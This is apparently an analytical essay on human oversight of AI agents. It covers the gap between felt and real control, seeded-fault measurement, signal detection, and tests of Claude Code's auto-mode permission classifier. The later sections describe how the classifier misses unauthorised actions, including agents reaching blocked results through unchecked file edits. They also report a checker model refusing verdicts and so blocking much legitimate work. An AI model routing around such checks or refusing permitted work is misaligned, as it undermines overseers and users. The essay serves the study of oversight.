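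Scores depended mostly on when players defended, and less on when they attacked. Players did best when they sent defending aircraft late and gradually, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once, as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad round, players who kept the same overall strategy often delayed their attack, against the attack adviser's recommendations, but didn't fix the timing of their defence, which hurt their scores more.

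Parakh and Feigh infer from changes in play that players blamed the wrong adviser. But both tasks drew on the same five aircraft, so players may have delayed the attack to keep more in reserve for defence. If so, they identified the problem correctly but chose a poor remedy. Players could also see running scores on the screen, so they got some feedback before the end.

With AI agents, the delay between an action and its result can be long. Suppose a developer has one agent write code and another test it, and a customer finds a fault a week later. The developer might start requiring her approval for every edit by the first agent, although the second would have caught the fault if it had been given better instructions. Approving each edit could make her feel more in control while similar faults continue to get through.

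### Losing practice

Handing over work can also gradually reduce an overseer's real control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people who oversee agents lose the skills they need to oversee them. It builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less its operators practise the work, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

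The paper adds that training could reinforce this decline. A tired overseer approves a plan because its summary reads well. If developers treat that approval as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce summaries that are easy to approve, which encourages the next overseer to check even less.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper's answer is that a search engine returns results for people to assess, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a long plan. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't explain why people would fail to adapt. Someone who reviews hundreds of actions might learn which mistakes to expect.

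Much of the paper's evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as brain recordings of people writing essays, and from users' own reports. The silent-defect experiment detected no effect of experience, but its sample was too small to rule one out. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months. If their skills faded while the agent kept producing good results, they might still feel in control as their real control fell.

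### Who takes the blame

When an agent causes harm, an approval on record makes it easy to blame the person who gave it. Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the people closest to automated systems are often blamed in this way. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

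One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that blaming the pilots alone for their errors overlooks how automation had left them with little practice for that situation and then suddenly returned control to them.

In Anthropic's study, 910 testers approved a dangerous command from an AI agent. Had the commands been real, the logs would have recorded a human approval each time, but not that most people miss such commands. Investigators could then have blamed each overseer for a common mistake, and an overseer who felt in control might even have accepted all of the blame. Some overseers may still be at fault, but if Elish is right, investigators should also ask who designed the role and whether anyone could have performed it well.

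In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe to adopt and by shifting responsibility to front-line staff. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

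Article 14 of the EU's AI Act answers part of this criticism. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

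Article 26 places some responsibility on the organisations that use these systems, which must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and overseers who are aware of overreliance can still rely too much on a system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* likewise objects that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but say little about whether they realistically can.

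These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 to postpone them. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so Article 14 may cover an agent that ranks job applicants but would not normally cover one that organizes a developer's files.

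A defender of such rules could reply to Elish and Green that naming an overseer at least gives someone a reason to check. If nobody in particular is responsible, everyone may assume that someone else is checking. This is a good reason to assign the role clearly, but it doesn't guarantee the person can perform it. Some of the test-track drivers crashed even though they knew they were responsible for the car.

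The overseer has more reason to check an agent's work when checking prevents more harm. Suppose a task has a 2% chance of causing harm for which she would take the blame. If careful checking stops 80% of such harm, her risk of blame falls to 0.4%. If it stops only 5%, her risk falls to 1.9%, and she has little reason to spend an afternoon checking. Her effort also depends on how much harm she believes checking can prevent, whether or not she is right.

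## How to measure the gap between felt and real control

A researcher can test whether an overseer is right about how much harm she prevents by asking her to estimate how many faults she catches, then comparing her estimate with the actual count. The researcher has to plant known faults, called seeded faults, in the agent's work or prompts, because otherwise nobody knows how many she missed.

One experiment came close to measuring both felt and real control in the same people. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students act as factory inspectors. On each trial, a student judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green square showed whether an automatic classifier had marked it defective. Half the students did an easy version of the task and half did a hard one. All worked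 with both an accurate classifier and a less accurate one.

Douer and Meyer measured each student's contribution as

contribution = H(choice, given the classifier's verdict) ÷ H(choice)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 for a student who always copies the classifier and 1 for a student whose choices have nothing to do with it. The students also rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. Both the measured contributions and the ratings correlated strongly with what Douer and Meyer's model predicted, which suggests that people have a fair sense of how much they add to a decision.

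But someone who ignored the classifier and tossed a coin would score 1, so this does not measure real control. Students with the hard task and the accurate classifier had a measured contribution of 46%, whereas the best use of the classifier would have given them 12%. If both kinds of error were equally common, their results correspond to about 15.9 errors per 100 items, compared with 12.5 for the classifier alone, so they would have done better by copying it. That makes their real control about 1 − 15.9/12.5, or −0.27. Researchers studying overseers therefore have to count harm and ask about felt control in matching units.

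### A protocol in five steps

1. **Define the faults that matter.** The researcher lists the kinds of harm to test for, such as deleting files that have no backup, and decides in advance what counts as stopping one. Borderline cases need a rule too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, counts it as a false alarm when someone refuses an action that breaks no written rule. That person should instead consult whoever has the authority to decide, so the protocol must give the overseer a way to do so.
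2. **Seed the faults at a low rate.** For example, 20 of 1,000 proposed actions could be faulty, at random positions, in a copy of the project where approving them does no damage.
3. **Ask about felt control before and after.** Before the session, the researcher asks, "If this agent proposed 100 faulty actions of these kinds, how many would you stop?" Afterwards, but before showing any results, the researcher asks what percentage of the faulty actions she thinks she did stop.
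4. **Score what she caught.** The record should show whether and when she stopped each seeded fault, and also which harmless actions she refused.
5. **Compare with a run without her.** The agent does the same tasks with the same seeded faults, while a program approves every prompt.

The last step matters because a catch rate can differ from real control. Suppose the agent, left alone, would repair four of the 20 faults itself, so that 16 do harm. The overseer stops three faults, but the agent would have repaired one of those anyway, so 14 still do harm. Her catch rate is 3/20, or 0.15, but her real control is 1 − 14/16, or 0.125. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), likewise counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Agents rarely do the same task twice in the same way, so the researcher needs several runs with the overseer and several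 without her.

Measuring the gap takes far more work than checking whether a company has an overseer, a stop button and a training course. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources.

### Asking for a number instead of a rating

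Suppose an overseer rates her control at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and then stops 15% of the faults. The gap is 65 points if the 4 is converted to 80%, or 60 points if it is converted to 75% because 4 is three of the four steps up from 1. Neither figure means anything, because nobody told her that a point on the scale stood for a certain share of faults.

Researchers can ask overseers to predict how many of 100 faults they would stop, then subtract the actual catch rate from the prediction, since both have the same units. But the prediction only measures expected performance, and someone who feels fully in charge of an agent could still expect to stop only 20. It therefore makes sense to also ask overseers to rate how in control they feel, and to use those ratings only for comparisons, such as whether people feel more in control with one interface than with another.

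Asking overseers beforehand how many faults they would stop can change how many they do stop, because it tells them to expect faults. A researcher can check for this by asking only a random half of the participants. If that half catches more, the question made them more alert. The prediction is also hard to make if overseers don't know what the faults look like. Showing them a few examples helps, but it also teaches them what to look for.

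### Predicting 80 and catching 3 of 20

Take the overseer from the earlier example, who refused 30 of 1,000 proposed actions and caught three of the 20 harmful ones. If she had predicted 80 out of 100, then

gap = 80 − 15 = 65 points

With only 20 faults, luck has a large effect on this result. The 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 3% to 38%, so the gap could be anything from 42 to 77 points. This shows that she overestimates herself, but not by how much. If she had predicted 30%, the same result couldn't have shown that she overestimates herself at all.

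More faults narrow the interval. The table assumes that she keeps catching 15% of them and that 2% of proposed actions are faulty.

| Seeded faults | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Actions she must review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 3% to 38% | 1,000 |
| 40 | 6 | 6% to 30% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 15 | 9% to 24% | 5,000 |
| 200 | 30 | 10% to 21% | 10,000 |

A rough formula for the number of faults needed is

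faults = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *w*²

where *p* is the expected catch rate and *w* is the acceptable error in either direction. For a catch rate of 15% and an error of five points, this gives 3.84 × 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 0.0025, or about 196. At 16 seconds per decision, 10,000 actions would take one person 44 hours.

Twenty people could share the work, with ten faults each. But faults reviewed by the same person are not independent, because a careless overseer tends to miss several. If the correlation between two results from the same person is 0.1, the 200 faults are worth only

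200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 105

independent ones. Sharing the work also yields the gap for the group, not for any one member. Anthropic's study went furthest in this direction, with one dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers. It put the group's catch rate within about two points, but a single command says almost nothing about how good a particular tester is.

### Approving by habit or failing to see the difference

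An overseer might miss 17 of 20 harmful actions because she approves nearly everything, or because harmful and harmless actions look alike to her. Signal detection theory, from psychology, separates these explanations using two quantities, sensitivity and the criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models as overseers, describes sensitivity as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion as where she draws the line between them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

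Calculating them requires the false refusal rate as well as the catch rate. The overseer refused 27 of the 980 harmless actions, or 2.8%. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard normal curve, with *z*(0.15) = −1.04 and *z*(0.028) = −1.92. Then

sensitivity = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false refusal rate) = −1.04 + 1.92 ≈ 0.9

criterion = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false refusal rate)] = −½ × (−2.96) ≈ 1.5

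A sensitivity of zero means she can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones at all. A positive criterion means she leans towards approving. Two other invented overseers with the same catch rate show why both figures are needed.

| | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Sensitivity | Criterion | Harmless refusals needed to catch half the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves by habit | 3 of 20 | 1 of 980 | 2.0 | 2.1 | About 20 |
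| Overseer in the example | 3 of 20 | 27 of 980 | 0.9 | 1.5 | About 185 |
| Cannot tell the difference | 3 of 20 | 147 of 980 | 0 | 1.0 | 490 |

The overseer who approves by habit could catch half of the harmful actions by refusing more often, and she would block few harmless ones. The overseer who cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones would have to refuse half of all actions to catch as many, so she needs better information or more training. A manager who saw only their catch rates would have treated all three overseers the same way.

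A tendency to approve isn't necessarily a mistake, since most actions are harmless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best place to draw the line. Simplified, an overseer should refuse when the evidence is more typical of a harmful action than of a harmless one by a factor of at least

(0.98 ÷ 0.02) × (cost of a false refusal ÷ cost of a miss)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the factor is 49. The overseer in the example refuses at a factor of about 3.7, as if a miss were 13 times as bad as a false refusal. That is overcautious if the agent can only damage scratch files and much too lax if it can erase a customer database. But changing her threshold would not solve the problem. If a miss were 100 times as bad, her best threshold would catch 89% of harmful actions but also refuse 64% of harmless ones, and few people would keep using an agent with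 so much of its harmless work blocked.

Sensitivity and criterion are also useful for comparing interfaces. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which AI tools lead two forensic analysts to use different decision strategies, which equal performance scores would hide. *Beyond Accuracy* considers the effect of showing an overseer a longer account of the steps behind an answer. The longer account could lower sensitivity by making errors harder to spot, or shift the criterion by making the overseer more suspicious.

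Both figures are uncertain with so few faults. If the catch rate is anywhere from 3% to 38%, her sensitivity could be from about 0.1 to 1.6. Someone who refused 30 actions at random would catch three or more harmful ones only about 2% of the time, so she probably has some ability, but it's hard to say how much. If she had caught none, the formula wouldn't give a finite sensitivity, because *z*(0) is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of faults, and to do the same for false refusals. With her actual results, this changes the sensitivity to 0.94 and the criterion to 1.44.

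A more serious difficulty is that the formula assumes harmful actions vary no more in how suspicious they look than harmless ones do. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this fails for airport X-rays. They asked professional baggage screeners to be more cautious than usual. Among the 21 who did start rejecting more bags, measured sensitivity to unfamiliar items fell from 1.63 to 1.27, although nothing suggested that they had become worse at searching. A different measure stayed about the same:

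*d*ₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(catch rate) − *s* × *z*(false refusal rate)]

Here *s* is the spread of the harmless cases divided by the spread of the harmful ones, and it was about 0.5 to 0.6 for X-rays. If *s* is 0.6 for the overseer in the example, her estimated sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.1. She would then be catching a few blatant harmful cases but barely able to tell the rest from harmless ones. But Sterchi and colleagues doubt that such values hold when sensitivity is low, and nobody has measured *s* for agents' commands. A researcher can estimate it by asking for a confidence rating with every decision, as Sterchi and colleagues did in a second experiment.

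### Testing each link separately

A low catch rate doesn't show whether the overseer failed to notice faults, misjudged them or acted too late, or whether the agent ignored her. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring, which depends on what the overseer can perceive, from intervention, which depends on what she can change. Suppose she watches an agent run without approval prompts, and the researcher plants 20 faults:

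| Link | Evidence | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the action | She opens its details or marks it for a closer look | 8 of 20 | 0.40 |
| Judges it correctly | She marks it as harmful | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| Acts in time | She presses "stop" before the damage | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| System obeys | The action does not finish | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

The rates multiply to 0.15 again, but the last two rest on five and four cases. Each link needs its own test.

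To tell whether the overseer failed to notice a fault or failed to judge it correctly, the researcher can show her the missed faults again after the session, mixed with harmless actions, and ask her to examine each one. If she now recognises a fault, she probably failed to notice it the first time. If she still approves it, she lacks either the knowledge or the information to judge it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes between whether the relevant cues are available and whether people detect them. Adding the missing details to some of the replayed actions would show whether she lacks knowledge or information.

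To measure the time to interrupt, the researcher can tell the overseer which action to stop and record how long she takes. That time has to be shorter than the time between a fault becoming visible and the damage being done. If she needs two seconds, she can stop an upload that takes a minute but not a deletion that takes a fifth of a second. This is her best possible time, because in a real run she would also have to read the command and decide whether to stop it.

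A script can test whether the system obeys, without a person. It can press "stop" at hundreds of random moments, including while the agent is deleting files or waiting for another program, and check what still runs afterwards. If the agent halts every time in *n* trials, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, so after 300 successful stops it is probably below 1%. The script should also refuse individual actions and check whether the agent then gets the same result another way.

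### Knowing which decisions were sound

An average gap of zero can hide large errors. If half of a group predict they will catch 80% of faults but catch 40%, while the other half predict 40% but catch 80%, the group looks perfectly calibrated although everyone is wrong by 40 points. The researcher should therefore also report the average size of the individual gaps, ignoring their direction. If each person is tested on only 20 faults, even people who know their true catch rate would show an average gap of up to about nine points by chance.

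A person can also judge her overall performance correctly without being able to tell which of her decisions were mistakes. Suppose two overseers each make 100 decisions and get 70 right, and after each decision they estimate the chance that it was right.

| | When right | When wrong | Average confidence | Mistakes found by rechecking the 30 least confident decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First overseer | 70% | 70% | 70% | About 9 |
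| Second overseer | 90% | 40% | 75% | 30 |

On average, the first overseer has no gap between felt and real control, while the second is five points too confident. But the second can tell which decisions to recheck. If the first rechecked 30 decisions, she would have to choose them at random, and would find only about nine of her 30 mistakes.

Researchers should analyse calibration separately for harmful and harmless actions, because the harmless ones otherwise dominate the result. The overseer who caught three of 20 harmful actions made the right decision on 956 of 1,000 actions. If she said she was 95% sure of each decision, she would be almost perfectly calibrated over the whole session, even though she missed 85% of the harmful actions. An overseer who approved everything would be right even more often, 98% of the time. A competent person may predict that she would catch 80% of harmful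 actions because she is usually right and takes that as evidence that she would usually catch a fault.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have seeded faults into routine work for decades. Threat image projection (TIP) software inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into those of real passengers' bags. When a screener sees a suspicious item and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The system also alerts screeners when they miss a projected item.

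The software's frequent fictional threats are supposed to keep screeners alert, since real bombs are extremely rare in baggage and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The results also measure screeners' performance. In the United States, airport security directors have to check the scores every month and send screeners who fall below a target to remedial training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the GAO, the government's audit office.

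In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat to 2.9% of bags. A common minimum for telling good screeners from weaker ones is a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in their scores reflects real differences between them. Reaching it took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the eighth, probably because most screeners were by then finding nearly all the projected items, and so differed less.

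Reliability grows with the length of a test in a predictable way. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has a reliability of

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If a test with 100 seeded faults has a reliability of 0.7, a test with 20 has a *k* of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.14 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.32. If overseers of AI agents differ from one another about as much as screeners do, a 20-fault test would be a poor basis for deciding who should do the job.

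Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through screening in their baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones. Results on seeded threats can therefore show who is better at the job or whether performance is changing, but not how many real threats get through.

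The system records hits and misses, but at most checkpoints it can't properly measure false alarms, which signal detection also requires, because screeners press the same button for real problems such as large bottles of liquid. Hofer and Schwaninger estimated how often each of 333 screeners raised an alarm on bags without a projected threat, and found rates from 0% to 19% (*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, 2005). Some screeners with high scores may simply have pressed the button more often. For checked luggage, which screeners inspect away from passengers, the software can show complete images of harmless bags and count the false alarms. False alarms are even easier to measure with an approval prompt, because a researcher can later examine every action the overseer refused.

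None of these studies asked screeners how many threats they expected to find, so the data are evidence about the method and about real control but not about the gap between felt and real control.

### When seeded faults mislead

Faults that are too easy to spot make overseers look better than they are. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images into which software had inserted a threat item. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because the item seemed to pass through other objects or because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The share was 8% when the software had placed the item in a bag or suitcase and 65% when it had placed it among loose things in a tray. Researchers who plant faults in an agent's work could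 run a similar check by asking experienced developers to sort planted faults from ones that agents have really made. If the developers can tell them apart, the study's participants might be able to as well.

Task difficulty also affects the gap, because it changes the catch rate but not the prediction. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, someone who predicted 50% would have looked overconfident on the task where 8% of people fixed the defect and underconfident on the one where 75% did. A catch rate therefore applies only to a stated mix of faults, ideally one drawn from records of the agent's actual mistakes.

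Seeding too many faults has a similar effect, since it keeps people more alert than their normal work would. Even a 2% fault rate may be far too high if real faults occur once in 10,000 actions. But at the real rate, a test would need 200,000 decisions to include 20 faults. A compromise is to test separate groups at, say, 1%, 3% and 10%. If the catch rate falls as faults become rarer, it is probably lower still in normal work.

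People may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In 2015, undercover testers got weapons and fake explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts (Fortune, 2015). Screeners had done better in the screening agency's own covert tests. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* explains that the agency often used local staff or other government employees as testers, whom screeners could recognise. Screeners did worse when outside contractors ran the tests. GAO reports that the agency concluded its earlier pass rates were probably too high. The 2015 results aren't directly comparable with scores for projected images, because those tests also involved body searches and equipment.

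Something similar may have happened in the experiment with silent defects. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but one participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that failing a task had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Hiding what the study measures, as Anthropic did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Researchers could also ask overseers to consent to occasional tests over several months of ordinary work, which is too long for them to stay on guard throughout.

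A task that nobody cares about has the opposite effect, since people check less than they would at work. Payment can help, but it also affects how sure people need to be of a fault before they reject something. Douer and Meyer took away two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting an intact one, and gave students with more points a better chance of a cash prize. If a study pays the same for every correct decision and faults are rare, an overseer can earn nearly the full amount by approving everything.

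Low stakes can distort the measured gap even if the overseer judges herself correctly. If researchers ask her how many of 100 faults she would stop, she may answer 80 with her own company's database in mind, then skim through a practice project because nothing depends on it. Her answer and her catch rate would then be about different work. Researchers have to ask specifically about the session she is about to do, and the test would be most useful in a copy of her own project.

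## Designs meant to keep felt control in line with real control

If an overseer expects to stop 80 of 100 faults but stops only 15, a designer can narrow the gap by helping her stop more or by showing her how few she stops. Other designs move her decision to a different point in the agent's run or hand part of her job to software. Most of the evidence on these designs is about real control, because researchers usually count errors or harmful actions without asking people how much control they felt.

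### Asking only about risky actions

Under tiered approval, an agent carries out routine actions on its own and asks only before actions that are irreversible or affect other people. The students studied by Pochampally and colleagues wanted something like this. They strongly wished the agent had asked before emailing a professor, but for the other four tasks, such as comparing internship offers, that wish averaged only 2.40 to 2.85 out of 5. High stakes alone did not make them want to be asked. Finding the right file to hand in for a grade scored lowest, probably because students could check the file before submitting it. The ratings don't measure how much control students felt or had.

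Fewer prompts leave more time for each one. Suppose that 50 of an agent's 1,000 actions are irreversible or affect other people, and that 12 of its 20 harmful actions are among them. If the overseer sees only those 50 and refuses two thirds of the harmful ones, she stops eight of the 20, so her real control is 0.4. People in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues refused about two thirds of harmful actions when they saw an action's full details, and at their speed 50 prompts take about half an hour. But the eight harmful actions outside those 50 run without her seeing them, so her real control can't exceed 0.6 however carefully she reads.

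The design therefore depends on sorting actions correctly, which is hard when a command that looks routine runs a script that emails a customer. Pochampally and colleagues suggest letting users set permissions by type of action, as they do for phone apps, but warn that too many options could lead people to choose settings that are far too loose or too strict.

People may not decide what to delegate based on risk. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students did 16 tasks on a content management site, 50 of them with an AI assistant. Whether a task involved reading, creating, changing or deleting records had no reliable effect on whether they delegated it. About half of the variation in how much they used the assistant came from consistent differences between people. If users set approval tiers in the same way, the settings would reflect their habits more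 than the risks. But the students had nothing at stake, and half of those with an assistant had been told to use it as much as possible.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, software makes most of the decisions about risky actions too. It has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Each proposed action goes through these steps:

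1. The user's own permission rules apply first. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would allow any code to run, such as one that permits every Python command.
2. File operations that Claude Code already allows inside the project folder go ahead without a further check. This was still the case in version 2.1.288, which *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used.
3. A classifier checks the remaining actions. A quick first stage allows those it judges safe, and a second stage reasons about the others before deciding.
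4. If the classifier blocks an action or returns no verdict, the action doesn't run. The agent gets a notice and looks for another way or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the output of earlier commands, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

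Manual approval returns only after repeated blocks, so a harmful action that the classifier misses does not bring the prompts back. They return when the agent keeps trying something dangerous or when the classifier keeps blocking legitimate work. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions, independently of one another, it will almost never block three in a row. If it wrongly blocks 37%, the chance that it blocks a given three consecutive legitimate actions is 0.37³, or about 5%.

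Auto mode's effect on felt control is unknown. The closest evidence is Yan's simulated day with an assistant, in which people still rated their control highly when they saw only the actions an automatic reviewer passed on to them.

### Company figures and independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers without saying whose files it may delete. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own. Yang and colleagues later ran the same tasks on a newer version of auto mode. The table compares both tests with Anthropic's figures, including the earlier ones that Ji and colleagues quote.

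| Test | Date and version | What it covered | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before April 2026 | Real use | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues | April 2026, a release no later than 4 April | Ambiguous tasks | 81.0% of all unauthorised actions; 70.3% of those the classifier saw | 31.9% |
| Anthropic | August 2026, no version given | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
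| Yang and colleagues | November 2026, version 2.1.311 | The same ambiguous tasks | 54% of those the classifier saw | 37% |

Ji and colleagues point out that the results are compatible, because recognising a dangerous command is a different problem from working out what an ambiguous request permits. Some of the missed actions also never reached the classifier. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were file edits inside the project, which skip the check. When the expected clean-up command was unavailable, agents edited files directly to get the same result, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions in those tasks.

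Even among the actions it checked, the classifier blocked unauthorised ones about as often as authorised ones (29.7% and 31.9%), so its signal-detection sensitivity on these tasks was about zero. In the November test, it blocked 46% of unauthorised actions and 37% of authorised ones, which is not a reliable difference either.

The fall in misses from 70.3% to 54% isn't good evidence of improvement. The November figure is based on only 24 unauthorised actions, and when Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24, the classifier missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

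Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code missed just one of the 24, but only because the model refused to give a verdict in any of the 197 cases that reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134. A stronger model in Codex did no better than the default one.

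Yang and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the misses. Across Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, 132 of 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier output, so the checkers could not know whose files the user meant. The user often does know, which is a good reason to ask her when a task's limits are unclear, even if a classifier is better at spotting obvious danger. But the study did not have people judge the same actions, so we can't say how much better people would do.

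### Approving a plan first

People might pay more attention to one decision about a plan than to dozens of decisions about commands. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people who used a simulated assistant for six tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. Some could edit the assistant's plan before it started, some could correct each action as it ran, some could do both, and some could do neither.

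Three of the six plans were flawed. In the currency task, for example, the plan put two exchanges into one step, and the assistant carried out only one. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, about 87% on average said they trusted a flawed plan to produce the right result. Letting people edit the plans did not reliably make their trust more accurate on any of the three flawed plans.

One group could not change anything, so the experiment shows what the assistant did without human help. The last column of the table counts every wrong result as equally harmful.

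| What people could change | Correct results | Real control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | Baseline |
| Each action | 53% | 1 − 47/46 ≈ −0.02 |
| The plan | 47% | 1 − 53/46 ≈ −0.15 |
| Both | 56% | 1 − 44/46 ≈ 0.04 |

None of these overall differences was statistically reliable, but the results varied by task. In the currency task, letting people edit the plan raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. In a task about setting alarms, the original plan was correct, and letting people change only the plan lowered correct results from 95% to 75%. In a travel task, the plan was sound but the assistant often picked an unsuitable itinerary. Letting people correct each action raised correct results from 6% to 23%, so most people still accepted a wrong itinerary.

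He and colleagues measured trust and confidence but not felt control. They report that taking part in planning and execution increased participants' mental workload and lowered their confidence in their decisions. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models. Better models should produce fewer flawed plans, but people would then have more good plans that they could make worse, and less reason to look for bad ones.

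Companies can also misread how people respond to plans. Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for designers, sets a target of more than 85% of plans accepted without edits. If 20% of plans were faulty, perfect reviewers would accept at most 80% and miss the target, while people who approved everything would reach 100%. A low acceptance rate can be a sign that an agent plans badly, but a high one doesn't show that people are catching its mistakes. The guide also recommends testing what people recall, which is a better measure of whether they read the plan.

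### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept a system's answer, for example by having them give their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that these designs made people less likely to accept wrong AI advice, but that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. For an AI agent, an approval prompt could ask the overseer to type the name of the folder the agent is about to delete.

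*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* recommends friction for a different reason. It argues that people lack an immediate feeling of agency over the results of their instructions, so designers who want them to take responsibility should prompt them to reflect and deliberately judge what they are responsible for.

This advice could widen the gap between felt and real control as easily as narrow it. A prompt such as "You are responsible for this action" may make an overseer feel more responsible without helping her tell whether the action is harmful. Friction improves real control only if it directs her attention to something she can judge. A question such as "Which of these files has no backup?" would do that better, as long as she can look up the answer.

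Friction also takes time. A five-second delay on each of 1,000 prompts would add 83 minutes, but on 50 prompts it would add about four. The paper cites an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2016) in which briefly locking the interface encouraged people to check their input, while longer locks encouraged them to switch to another task. People could also get used to a forced question, as they do to warnings, which is another reason to reserve it for the riskiest actions.

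### Saying exactly what the agent may do

Specific instructions can prevent some unauthorised actions, leaving fewer for anyone to catch. Yang and colleagues gave each agent 32 requests of each kind in the table. The percentages show the share of requests for which the agent proposed at least one unauthorised action.

| How the request described the target | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
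| By name | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| By one ticket number | 6% | 44% | 22% |
| By a range of ticket numbers | 38% | 63% | 34% |
| By a range, without the word "my" | 31% | 75% | 31% |

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state its limits. For the file clean-up, the sentence limited the agent to deleting development-environment files belonging to a certain user and a certain part of the software. When Claude Code's classifier judged the same recorded actions again, its miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its rate of wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%.

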